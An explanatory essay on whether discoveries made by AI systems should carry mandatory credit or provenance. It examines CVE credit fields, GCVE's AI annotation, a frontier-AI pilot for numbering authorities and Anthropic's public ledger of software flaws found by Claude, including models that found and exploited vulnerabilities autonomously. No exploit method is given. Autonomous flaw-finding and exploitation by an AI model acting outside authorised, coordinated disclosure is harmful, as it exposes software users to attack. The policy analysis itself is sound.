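# Should discoveries made by AI systems carry mandatory credit or provenance?

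## What credit and provenance mean for a discovery made with AI

An AI-made discovery is a new result to which an AI system contributed a substantive step, with or without a person directing it. The result may be a security flaw in a program, a mathematical proof, a chemical compound or an invention. Credit means publicly naming who or what made the discovery, as author, inventor or finder. Provenance is a record of how the discovery came about: which model was used, what people did, what checks they ran, and when. Journals, software projects, patent offices and lawmakers have to decide whether to require either.

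Credit can be awkward to assign even in a small case. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes spending six hours with two free AI models and finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin that runs on more than 40,000 websites. The flaw now has a CVE record, a public entry that identifies a software vulnerability by a unique number. Otto followed the AI's instructions, at first without knowing what some of the terms meant, and hesitates over the pronoun when telling the story, writing "I (We?)".

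Otto carried out the steps that found the flaw in the plugin, and the AI models supplied most of the know-how. Otto wrote an article about the AI's part in the discovery, but the flaw itself would look the same whoever had found it, and an expert who reproduces it learns only that it is real. The plugin's developer can repair the code without knowing about the models, but anyone trying to judge how much skill an attacker still needs would want to know what the models contributed.

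### Three duties

A rule about AI-made discoveries can require people to name the AI system as author, inventor or finder, to declare that they used AI in the work (an AI-use statement), or to keep a provenance record that others can check. In debates, people often confuse these duties, partly because writers use "disclosure" for any of them.

Authorship carries responsibility as well as honour, and much of the resistance to naming AI systems as authors comes from that responsibility. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that an author has to answer for the work and consent to its publication, and that current AI systems can do neither because they are not moral agents. They would still have scientists report what the AI did, much as they report using a statistics package or an electron microscope. They also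 suggest giving each AI research agent a tracking number, which would confer no authorship but, like an instrument's serial number, would let others trace a recurring error through the papers the agent contributed to.

Critics object that when an AI agent does nearly all the work, the people listed as authors may not have earned authorship either. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should then contribute more from the start. That protects the meaning of authorship but requires human work that the discovery may not have needed.

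An AI-use statement can be quite informative. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed ones, and opens with an example. It states that the author used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, lists four specific tasks, and says that a person wrote all the text. Readers have to take these details on trust.

A provenance record is meant to reduce that need for trust. Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, says the record should include the task, the model, the kind of material the user entered, the prompts (the instructions a user gives a model) or at least their type, what the user did with the output, and how a person verified it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes attaching a machine-readable record to every scientific claim. It would cover the evidence, the simulations,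 the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, and list human and machine contributions separately. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes a shorter record that researchers would keep while they work, so that others could check the choices AI influenced.

Each duty can exist without the others. Resnik and colleagues would require a statement that AI was used but would not allow the AI to be listed as an author. A company could keep a complete record and show it only to a regulator, and the public would never learn that AI took part. Cwik accepts private or redacted records where the material is confidential or proprietary. Credit can also leave the AI's role unclear. Calif's *php2shell*, a security firm's account of two serious flaws in the web programming language PHP, credits the find to "Calif, OpenAI and Wiz". A statement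 from OpenAI, reported in EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), established that Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two.

*Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, a study of scientific papers, found that an AI-use statement does not reliably indicate that a paper shares its code or data, even when the statement names the tool and its purpose. A regulator who wants reproducible work therefore has to ask for it separately from disclosure. A good provenance record also does not settle who deserves credit. It can establish that AI took part, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out, but people still have to decide whether that was acceptable, how it should affect credit, and whether any person owns the resulting judgment.

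### What a mandate has to settle

Whichever duty lawmakers or editors choose, they have to say who receives the information, which could be the public, a journal editor, a software maintainer (the person who looks after a program's code) or a government body. According to the legal briefing *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the United States has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War are to work with AI developers to confirm and repair flaws that AI systems find. A company that reports to such a body may have told nobody outside the government. In scholarly publishing, some publishers want authors to share prompts only with editors who ask for them, while some scholars want the prompts attached to every submission.

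Timing matters most where early publication does harm. Publishing a software flaw before the maker has repaired it gives attackers time to exploit it. The finder can instead publish a hash commitment, a fingerprint of a secret text that anyone can check against the text once it is released. This establishes the date without revealing the content. In research, by contrast, scientists have reason to record AI use early, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. Cwik cites studies in which detection tools missed text that AI had rewritten and flagged text that human scientists had written.

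People who otherwise agree are divided over how much detail to require. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) is near the demanding end. It asks researchers to declare which kinds of contribution AI made (suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code and so on) and who was responsible for verifying each one. It also asks for the model's exact version, the date of access, the system prompts and the sampling parameters, which control how much the output varies. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (2026), accept that sort of detail where a result's validity depends on it, as in data analysis or coding, but reject compulsory submission of every prompt and output for ordinary help with writing. They would still require a routine declaration in every manuscript, even if no AI was used. Cwik also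 matches the record to the use, proposing a minimal one for language polishing and an extended one where AI affected analysis or interpretation.

Someone then has to check, and Earp and colleagues observe that journal reviewers know their subject but have no training in judging from a transcript how much of a paper a person contributed. Technical schemes help with part of the problem. Under the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft standard for web pages, authors simply declare how far AI was involved in a piece of text. The group contrasts this with C2PA, a system that binds cryptographically signed claims about origin to a file. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and describes a hypothetical system in which researchers hash every step of the scientific process onto a ledger that nobody can alter. Such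 a ledger would expose later tampering but not entries that were false from the start.

The remaining choice is the penalty. Earp and colleagues would keep the existing arrangement, in which authors attest that they meet the criteria for authorship and face misconduct procedures if they lie. Resnik and colleagues would also hold scientists responsible for what their AI agents do, and consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing its output. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that people have little reason to describe their AI use truthfully if doing so reduces their credit by default or creates a presumption of misconduct. A rule that penalised only false statements would at least not discourage honest ones.

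### From search aid to autonomous finder

AI's part in a discovery can be anything from looking up a reference to choosing the problem. King describes the range in six levels, defined by how much people intervene:

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs only the calculations or searches a user requests | Frame the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
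| 1 | Completes one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Selects and runs experiments and updates its model within a set question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Runs a research programme, including its own subsidiary questions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
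| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

Other scales divide the range differently. Resnik and colleagues use four stages, from no AI at all to a fully autonomous researcher. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports that recent surveys have largely stopped classifying systems as simply automated or not, and gives "tool", "analyst" and "scientist" as a typical replacement. A system that feeds its own results into its next step is at level 4, the top level, in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) but at level 3 in King's scheme, so answers to a form that asked for "autonomy level" without naming a scale would not be comparable.

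A yes-or-no rule has worse problems. Otto and OpenAI would both answer "yes", although Otto was a novice following instructions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found two zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) on its own during an evaluation. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported those findings when OpenAI gave the model its highest rating for cyber risk. Resnik and colleagues note that AI is now also part of search engines, word processors and laboratory equipment. If all of that counts, nearly every researcher must answer "yes" and the answer carries no information. They would therefore limit the duty to substantial and deliberate uses.

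It is sometimes unclear whether AI made a discovery. One PHP bug had stumped human developers for two years before AI-assisted researchers turned it into working exploits within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Whether AI "found" the bug depends on whether the discovery was noticing it or seeing what an attacker could do with it.

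Grading is better, though the obvious grades can also mislead. Otto belongs at about King's level 2 because a person chose the plugin and carried out the instructions, but the expertise came almost entirely from the models. King warns that autonomy should be reported separately from capability, and the WordPress case seems to support this. A useful statement would cover both what the AI contributed and how freely it ran.

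### The arguments on each side

The case for mandates begins with capability monitoring, which means judging what AI systems can now do from the record of what they have discovered. Outsiders cannot test some of these systems. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes critical flaws in browsers and operating systems that an unreleased internal model found. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Google analysis which found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Nobody can make that comparison unless finders label which flaws AI discovered.

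Accountability requires someone to answer questions and correct the record when a result turns out to be wrong or harmful. Investigators also need documentation of who or what did each part of the work.

Other researchers have a claim to know what produced a result, because they cannot properly evaluate or repeat it otherwise. For a discovery made with AI, that includes the model's version and settings.

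Fair credit depends on attribution, which *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes as tracing claims to their sources and credit to authors. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, credit and financial reward may become unfairly centralised without a structured way to separate human from AI contributions.

Companies object on grounds of commercial secrecy, since a detailed record would show competitors their prompts, working methods and unreleased models, which can be valuable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adds that if an AI system's invention cannot be patented as such, its owner may choose to keep it secret.

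The security argument is that details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, and an account of how someone found it may help them too. Booth (2026) reported in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that details leaked online and attempted exploits surged while researchers were racing to patch PHP in October 2026.

Gaming a rule means meeting or evading it in ways that defeat its purpose. Earp and colleagues argue that people who contributed little have the strongest reason to hide their AI use or falsify the record. A company that sells AI is instead tempted to overstate what its model did.

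The administrative burden of disclosure falls on honest authors. Earp and colleagues estimate that finding, exporting, redacting and anonymising the prompts behind one paper may take many hours, and that the transcripts of a complex collaboration might run to thousands of pages, which editors and unpaid reviewers would then have to read. Earp and colleagues expect that some otherwise honest authors would avoid this work by not declaring AI use at all.

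## The CVE database, where naming an AI finder is optional

Anyone counting the software flaws that AI systems have found will probably start with the CVE records. The organisations that write these records can name an AI finder, but no rule requires it.

### Who writes a CVE record, and for whom

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, and the cybersecurity agency CISA funds it. The database held 327,000 records in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers and publish records, and there were 502 of them at the end of March. Many are software makers that cover their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams, security researchers and companies that run bug bounties,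 which pay people for reporting flaws.

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, sets out which CNA writes a record. The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, usually the product's maker, must get the first opportunity. If the flaw is already public and this CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, directs another CNA to assign a number. The finder therefore often has no control over the record. A company whose AI system finds a flaw in another company's product normally reports it, and the other company writes the record.

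A CVE record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, give the flaw's type or cause, describe the flaw in English and link to at least one public source other than the record itself. Some records also need a tag, such as the one for products that no longer receive fixes. The rules recommend listing the repaired versions. A record can be complete without explaining how anyone found the flaw.

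Making it optional to name an AI finder suits the people who use the records most. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September mention scanning, scoring, incident response and exploit tracking. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that it will now do so only for records that meet set criteria, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. An administrator deciding which machines to patch first needs the severity and the affected versions, whoever found the flaw.

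### Credit in an optional field

Rule 5.2.4 forbids CNAs from crediting "people, organizations, or tools" in a record's description. They may give credit in their own advisories or in the optional "credits" and "source" elements of the CVE Record Format. Under Rule 5.1.13, a record may contain optional elements, so CNAs may leave the credits empty.

The rules give no reason for keeping credit out of the description, though a neighbouring rule bars advertising there. A company selling AI security tools would like its model's name to appear in thousands of permanent public descriptions. As a result of the credit rule, searching the descriptions for an AI model's name should mostly turn up flaws in that model's own software. Any record of the flaws the model found would be in the credits.

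Each entry in the credits field consists of a piece of text, the language of that text and, optionally, a type:

| Credit type | Whom or what it credits |
|---|---|
| Finder | Whoever identified the flaw |
| Reporter | Whoever notified the maker or a CNA |
| Analyst | Whoever confirmed the flaw or its severity |
| Coordinator | Whoever organised the response |
| Remediation developer | Whoever prepared the fix |
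| Remediation reviewer | Whoever reviewed the fix |
| Remediation verifier | Whoever tested the fix |
| Tool | Software that helped to find the flaw |
| Sponsor | Whoever supported the work |
| Other | Any other role |

A CNA can list an AI system as a tool, in line with Resnik and colleagues' comparison of AI to an instrument. But "tool" also covers fuzzers, which feed software malformed input until it crashes. Security researchers used fuzzers long before language models, so counting tool entries would not show how many flaws AI found. "Finder" is not limited to humans either, so one CNA might list Claude as a finder while another lists it as a tool.

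The credit types also don't record how much the AI did. The same entry would fit a model that explained one confusing function to an expert and a model that searched the whole program unaided. There is no separate field for the model's version, though a CNA could type it into the text. If a record lists two finders and one tool, the reader cannot tell which finder used the tool. An "analyst" entry can at least show that somebody checked the flaw.

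A missing tool credit is harder to interpret. The finder may have found the flaw by hand or used AI without mentioning it, or the CNA may have known about the AI and left the field blank. Anybody counting the CVEs credited to Anthropic, for instance, has to search free text for names and cannot estimate from the records how many credits are missing.

Credit depends on the CNA's policy and the reporter's wishes. For example, OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, credits reporters by name, alias or affiliation if they ask, but its policy makes no provision for naming an AI system they used. The policy covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, and OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. If an OpenAI model found a flaw on those servers during internal testing and engineers repaired it, the flaw would probably not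 appear on the CVE list.

Allowing an alias protects researchers who prefer to stay anonymous, and compulsory credit would remove that protection. A compulsory AI-use statement could preserve it, because a record can include the fact that AI took part without identifying the person who ran it.

### The pilot for frontier AI companies

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official whose branch oversees the CVE Program, told a conference that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in it. The program then drew up the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which gives these companies a way to become CNAs for flaws their research uncovers in other people's software. The pilot is based on a concern that they may find flaws at a scale, speed and breadth that existing CNA processes cannot handle.

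The conditions are stricter than those for ordinary CNAs. For each flaw, the company must provide reproducible evidence and human validation, assign a category from the standard list of weaknesses, and identify the product by its repository or download. It must notify the maker before going public and, where feasible, propose a fix. It must also judge whether the flaw matters in realistic installations, and should not assign a CVE number to one that doesn't.

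None of the conditions requires the company to state which model found the flaw, how independently the model worked, or even that AI was involved. The evidence and the human check let others confirm that a flaw is real, which helps a maintainer with a queue of doubtful reports, but they don't show what the model can do.

The program also expects the companies to use AI in preparing the records. It recommends having a language model propose and compare fixes and attempt an SSVC analysis, a method for deciding how urgently to act on a flaw. It supplies sample prompts but does not require anyone to mark which parts of a record a model wrote.

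The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August describe the pilot as a way to bring in and evaluate organisations with significant capability and potential scale. Neither the minutes nor the pilot document names a company that has joined. In April, Johannes Kaspar Clos, a disclosure expert at the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, named Anthropic as a potential CNA and said he would welcome AI companies in the role.

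Once companies do join, their names on records will be an unreliable sign that AI made the discovery, because the pilot restricts which records they can publish. A participant may not assign a number when the product's maker is a CNA, as Microsoft and Red Hat are. It must tell other makers that they can choose a different CNA, and may publish a record itself only if 72 hours pass without one. Many AI discoveries in the most widely used software will therefore appear in records that the software's maker wrote, and readers will see the AI's role only if the maker chose to credit it.

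This also makes the pilot harder to evaluate. After six months the program will review the pilot's outcomes, risks, burden and value to the people who use CVE records. It can easily count the records that participants publish, but it cannot reliably trace the flaws they reported to other CNAs unless participants keep their own lists and share them.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August record that the board discussed AI-assisted discovery and decided to convene a small group to review credit, duplicate findings and related concerns. The group may recommend changes or confirm that none are necessary. The board approved version 4.2.0 the next day, and none of the changes in its revision history concerns credit.

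Those same minutes end with a disclosure that Microsoft Teams Copilot produced the first draft and suggested summaries, and that the program reviewed and edited the result. CNAs don't have to include a comparable disclosure in CVE records.

### GCVE's annotation, field by field

GCVE, a separate system for numbering vulnerabilities with its own numbering authorities, has a format for statements of this kind. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026), also known by its reference number BCP-05-X-01, adds a block of structured data to a vulnerability record. Its main fields compare with CVE credits as follows:

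| GCVE field | What it can contain | Nearest equivalent in CVE credits |
|---|---|---|
| `ai_level` | none, assisted, augmented or generated | No equivalent |
| `review_status` | none, partial or full | An "analyst" credit, which names a checker but not the extent of the check |
| `models` | Name, version, provider, where the model ran, identifier, link | A "tool" credit in free text |
| `scope` and `field_name` | The whole record, or one named part of it | No equivalent |
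| `description` | Free text on what the AI did | Free text in any credit |

The four values of `ai_level` run from least to most AI involvement. "None" means that no AI or automated processing took place. "Assisted" means that a human analyst remained the main author or decision-maker. "Augmented" means that AI materially enriched, transformed, classified or summarised the information, and "generated" means that it produced the content with little or no human-authored input. The `review_status` field records whether a person checked all, some or none of that output.

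When `ai_level` is "none", the publisher must leave out `review_status` and `models`, so that a record cannot appear to name a model that nobody used. At other levels, the publisher should fill in `review_status` and name the models if it knows them. An optional field, `gna_source`, identifies the numbering authority that ran or vouched for a particular model's contribution. This lets readers distinguish the original publisher's use of AI from what a second organisation added later.

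The value "none" lets a publisher declare that no AI was involved. CVE credits cannot distinguish that case from one in which the publisher did not address the question. The block is optional, though GCVE recommends it whenever AI contributed. GCVE warns readers to treat the entries as signals about provenance and trust that are not guaranteed to be correct.

It is unclear whether GCVE's scheme covers finding the flaw. Its stated purpose is to annotate records where AI played a part in "their creation, enrichment, or analysis". Its examples are a model that summarised a vendor's advisory, a system that tidied a list of affected products and a classifier that estimated severity. The definitions of the higher levels concern content and information. One item in the scope, automated systems that "assisted human analysts", is broad enough to include a search for bugs, but none of the examples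 involves one and no field describes one.

Read in the ordinary way, the `ai_level` annotation can therefore mislead readers about whether AI found a flaw. If a model found the flaw on its own and a volunteer wrote the record by hand, the correct value would be "none". If a person found the flaw after months of work and a language model shortened the description, the value would be "assisted" or higher. A researcher who used `ai_level` to track what AI systems can discover would instead be measuring how organisations write their records.

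If the standard lists have no suitable label, GCVE lets a publisher invent one, provided that it has a clear prefix such as "ai:custom-" and the publisher documents it. A publisher could create a label for flaws that AI discovered and explain the details in the free-text description. But each publisher would then have its own label and its own idea of what counts, which is also the problem with CVE's "tool" credits.

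### One credit written in both formats

CVE-2026-4747 is a flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Its published credit reads "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Carlini is a security researcher at Anthropic, and Claude is Anthropic's AI model. The simplest way to put this into the CVE format is to keep the sentence whole:

```json
"credits": [
  { "lang": "en", "type": "finder",
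    "value": "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" }
]
```

This keeps the word "using", which tells a human reader how Carlini and Claude were related. To a program, however, the whole string is the name of one finder, and a count of tool entries would miss Claude altogether. The CNA could instead separate the two:

```json
"credits": [
  { "lang": "en", "type": "finder", "value": "Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic" },
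  { "lang": "en", "type": "tool", "value": "Claude" }
]
```

Software can now identify Claude as a tool, but the entry no longer links the tool to the person who used it, although the link is easy to guess when there is only one finder. Whoever splits the line must also decide how to record "Anthropic", which in the original may be Carlini's employer, Claude's maker or both. Neither form of the credit shows which Claude model or version was used, or whether Carlini directed the search step by step or set it running and checked the result.

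In GCVE's format, a publisher who stretched the annotation to cover discovery could write:

```json
"ai_annotations": [
  { "scope": "record",
    "description": "Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find this flaw.",
    "ai_level": "assisted",
    "models": [
      { "name": "Claude", "provider": "Anthropic", "source": "other" }
    ] }
]
```

The model and its maker now have separate fields, and the version could have one too if the credit line had included it. Carlini has no field and appears only in the free text. The value "assisted" is a guess, since "using Claude" could describe anything from light help to near-total automation. It is also unclear from the credit line whether anyone reviewed the AI's output, and `review_status` has no value for "unknown", so the example omits that field.

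The annotation could also mislead, because a reader who knows GCVE's definitions would take "assisted" to mean that AI helped with the record, which the published credit does not state. To apply the format as written, the publisher would have to ask whoever drafted the FreeBSD record whether they had used AI, and the answer might well be "none".

A record with both the credits and the annotation would preserve more information than either alone. It would still lack a field for how independently the AI had searched, which is the detail someone monitoring AI capabilities would want most.

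### What a compulsory field would take

The CVE Program could introduce such a field mostly through its existing rules. Rule 5.1.12 obliges CNAs to meet any requirement in the approved record format, so the program could make a field compulsory by changing the format. CNAs must already use certain tags in some cases. If a CNA repeatedly broke the rules, a Root would have to review the case and the board could revoke the CNA's status. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, described a proposal to formalize the program, but officials warned against rules that could limit its ability to adapt. That objection would apply to a statute dictating individual fields but not to a change by the board.

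The board has shown that it will tighten a rule when it sees a need. In September it planned to replace "SHOULD" with "MUST" in the provisions calling for one CVE number per vulnerability, and to develop penalties that escalate from a notice to removal from the program. A CNA facing rising volumes had been grouping several flaws in one record, and participants were concerned that this disrupts security tools that need to identify each flaw separately. Leaving out an AI credit doesn't disrupt these tools. Requiring one would mostly benefit researchers and officials trying to follow what AI can do, and the program does not primarily serve them.

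A CNA also knows only what the reporter tells it. The rules already recommend that CNAs ask whether a requester has approached another CNA about the same flaw, and they could also recommend asking whether AI found it. In most cases, nobody could check the answer. A freelance researcher who expects maintainers to dismiss AI-generated reports has a reason to answer "no", while an AI company is tempted to answer "yes". The totals would therefore contain errors in both directions, and there is no reason to suppose that they would cancel out.

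CNAs are already struggling with volume, according to participants in the CVE Program's July forum on AI-enabled discovery (CVE Program, 2026). Requiring a full provenance record for every flaw would make that worse, but a single field with a few levels of AI involvement would take seconds to fill in. It would need an "unknown" option, because the CNA may have no contact with the finder. Busy CNAs would probably overuse that option, but counting the "unknown" entries would at least show how often this information is missing, which empty credits fields don't show.

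Secrecy is a weaker objection to mandatory credit here than elsewhere. CVE rules require a CNA to reject a number it has assigned unless the flaw is made public, and a public reference must exist by the time the record appears. Adding that AI found the flaw gives an attacker very little beyond what the description already contains. A company that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model could declare AI involvement without naming the model.

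Even a well-kept field would cover only part of what AI systems find. Rule changes cannot apply retroactively, so the records CNAs have already published would stay as they are. Flaws that a company keeps to itself get no public record, and the rules advise against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. The information would also come late, because a CVE record appears only after a model has found a flaw and somebody has made it public. Clos told Infosecurity Magazine that he would have preferred companies to disclose what models like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, can do before the products reach the market.

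## Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities found by Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of high-severity flaws in other organisations' software. It also launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools. Because Anthropic kept the model from the public, most outsiders who wanted to judge its ability had to track down the flaws it had found.

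### Forty credits in five wordings

On 15 April VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published the results of searching every CVE record for the word "Anthropic". It found the word in 75 records. In 35 of them the flaw was in one of Anthropic's own tools or a third-party integration. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them. VulnCheck could tie only one of the 40, the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, to Glasswing. It needed Anthropic's announcement to do so because the record's credit line mentions neither Glasswing nor Mythos.

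The 40 credits used five different wordings:

| Credit line | Records |
|---|---|
| Seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic" | 28, all in Firefox |
| "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | 9 (eight in wolfSSL, one in NGINX) |
| "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" | 1, in FreeBSD |
| "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | 1, in wolfSSL |
| Two researchers at the security firm Aisle, and "Alex Gaynor (Anthropic)" | 1, in OpenSSL |

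The last two lines don't mention AI. But according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found the wolfSSL flaw that the record credits to Carlini alone, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates. A count of AI discoveries based on the credits would list one of the model's best-known finds as human work.

The Firefox credits cover a mixture of AI and human work. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, reporting the first after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers each checked that first flaw before the team filed it, and Mozilla later asked for the remaining findings in bulk, without individual checks. Anthropic said Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw with full autonomy. The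 credit lines for the two cases are nearly identical and neither names the model, so they can't be used to measure progress between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

In February, Anthropic reported more than 500 flaws found with Claude and described three. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, tried to trace those three and found no CVE for any. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about the flaws' importance, which is possible, since a project can fix a bug without treating it as a vulnerability.

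VulnCheck asked Anthropic for a single page listing everything its researchers and Glasswing had found. On 22 May, Anthropic published a dashboard and ledger that cover less than that.

### From candidate to patch

The ledger covers flaws that Claude models find in open-source software. When it launched, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 projects, according to a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The ledger leaves out flaws that partners find in their own products, such as the 271 that Mozilla found and fixed in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, and the 2,000 bugs that Cloudflare found in its own systems.

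A finding starts as a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model has found but no one has checked. Anthropic may pass it to one of six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Otherwise Anthropic sends it straight to the maintainer without that check, as some maintainers request. The maintainer then decides whether to fix the flaw and whether to publish an advisory.

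Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 36.6% of reports |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 63.4% of reports |
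| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports, 1.7% of candidates |

Maintainers and other authorities had also issued 230 CVE numbers, about one for every 22 reports, and 503 GitHub security advisories for findings in the ledger. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the 2 November totals for reports and patches.

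The low share of patches is weak evidence that the flaws are unimportant. Anthropic said in May that the share was low because maintainers had not had much time, some had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, and many were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. Lack of time should explain less of the gap by November, because the 90-day period for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, they would cover about 40% of them.

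The number of candidates is a poor measure of skill too. Between May and November it rose from 23,019 to 37,966, and the number Anthropic had not reported grew from about 21,400 to 32,900. A company can raise the number of candidates by scanning more code with the same model. An outsider would need to know how much code each model searched, and at what cost, to turn the count into a rate.

The ledger also combines the work of Mythos Preview, other models of its class and other Claude models. No published field identifies which model found a particular flaw, so readers cannot tell from the ledger whether a newer model finds flaws that an older one missed.

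### When the public learns of a flaw

Each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report gets an entry in the ledger. Readers can see more of it as the process continues:

1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the entry contains only a hash commitment and a date.
2. Once Anthropic has sent the report, it adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings.
3. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the project's name, the type of flaw and an identifier, which normally links to the full text.

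Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the disclosure window. Flaws reported before 2027 have a 90-day deadline. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. It normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It may grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress, and it aims for a seven-day deadline if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

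Under the policy, Anthropic clearly labels reports that come from AI-powered discovery and the origin of any patch it suggests. The maintainer therefore receives an AI-use statement privately, when it is most useful for deciding how carefully to check the report, but is not obliged to pass it on.

The policy also states that a human security researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding that Anthropic reports. This is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, where 63% of reports went out without the outside firms' check and carry a warning that they may contain false positives. Anthropic has since extended the practice of sending unchecked reports with OSS Scanner, a service launched in October that sends reports to enrolled projects before any person has looked at them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026).

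### What the hash commitment proves

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 128 hexadecimal digits. The string for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 01dedd5de4ef, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to 18f4f4bd4196. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its string, or to find a second text that produces the same string.

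Suppose that Claude finds a flaw in a program called "parser". Anthropic writes the details in a standard layout, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, so that everyone will hash exactly the same characters:

```json
{"bug_class":"oob-write","description":"A long file name overruns a buffer.","project":"example/parser","title":"Heap overflow in parser"}
```

Anthropic first publishes only a hash of the text, then publishes the text itself months later, when the disclosure window has closed. Anyone can then hash the text and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. If Anthropic had changed even one word in the meantime, the two would not match.

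The real documents are longer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists their contents, including the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it, the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, and a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. If a firm later revises its rating, the finding's card shows the new rating beside the original. This stops Anthropic from quietly improving its predictions after seeing the outcome.

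A matching hash proves that the text has not changed since Anthropic published the hash, but not that Claude found the flaw, since Anthropic could publish the same kind of hash for a flaw that an employee found by hand. The documents have no field for the model or for what people did, so Anthropic has made no commitment about either. The evidence that Claude made the discovery is Anthropic's own statement, supported in some cases by what maintainers and outside firms have seen.

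The ledger's commitment dates are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that a hash existed by the time someone saved a copy of the page. An independent timestamp for each hash would be an inexpensive fix, and any rule that requires commitments should require one.

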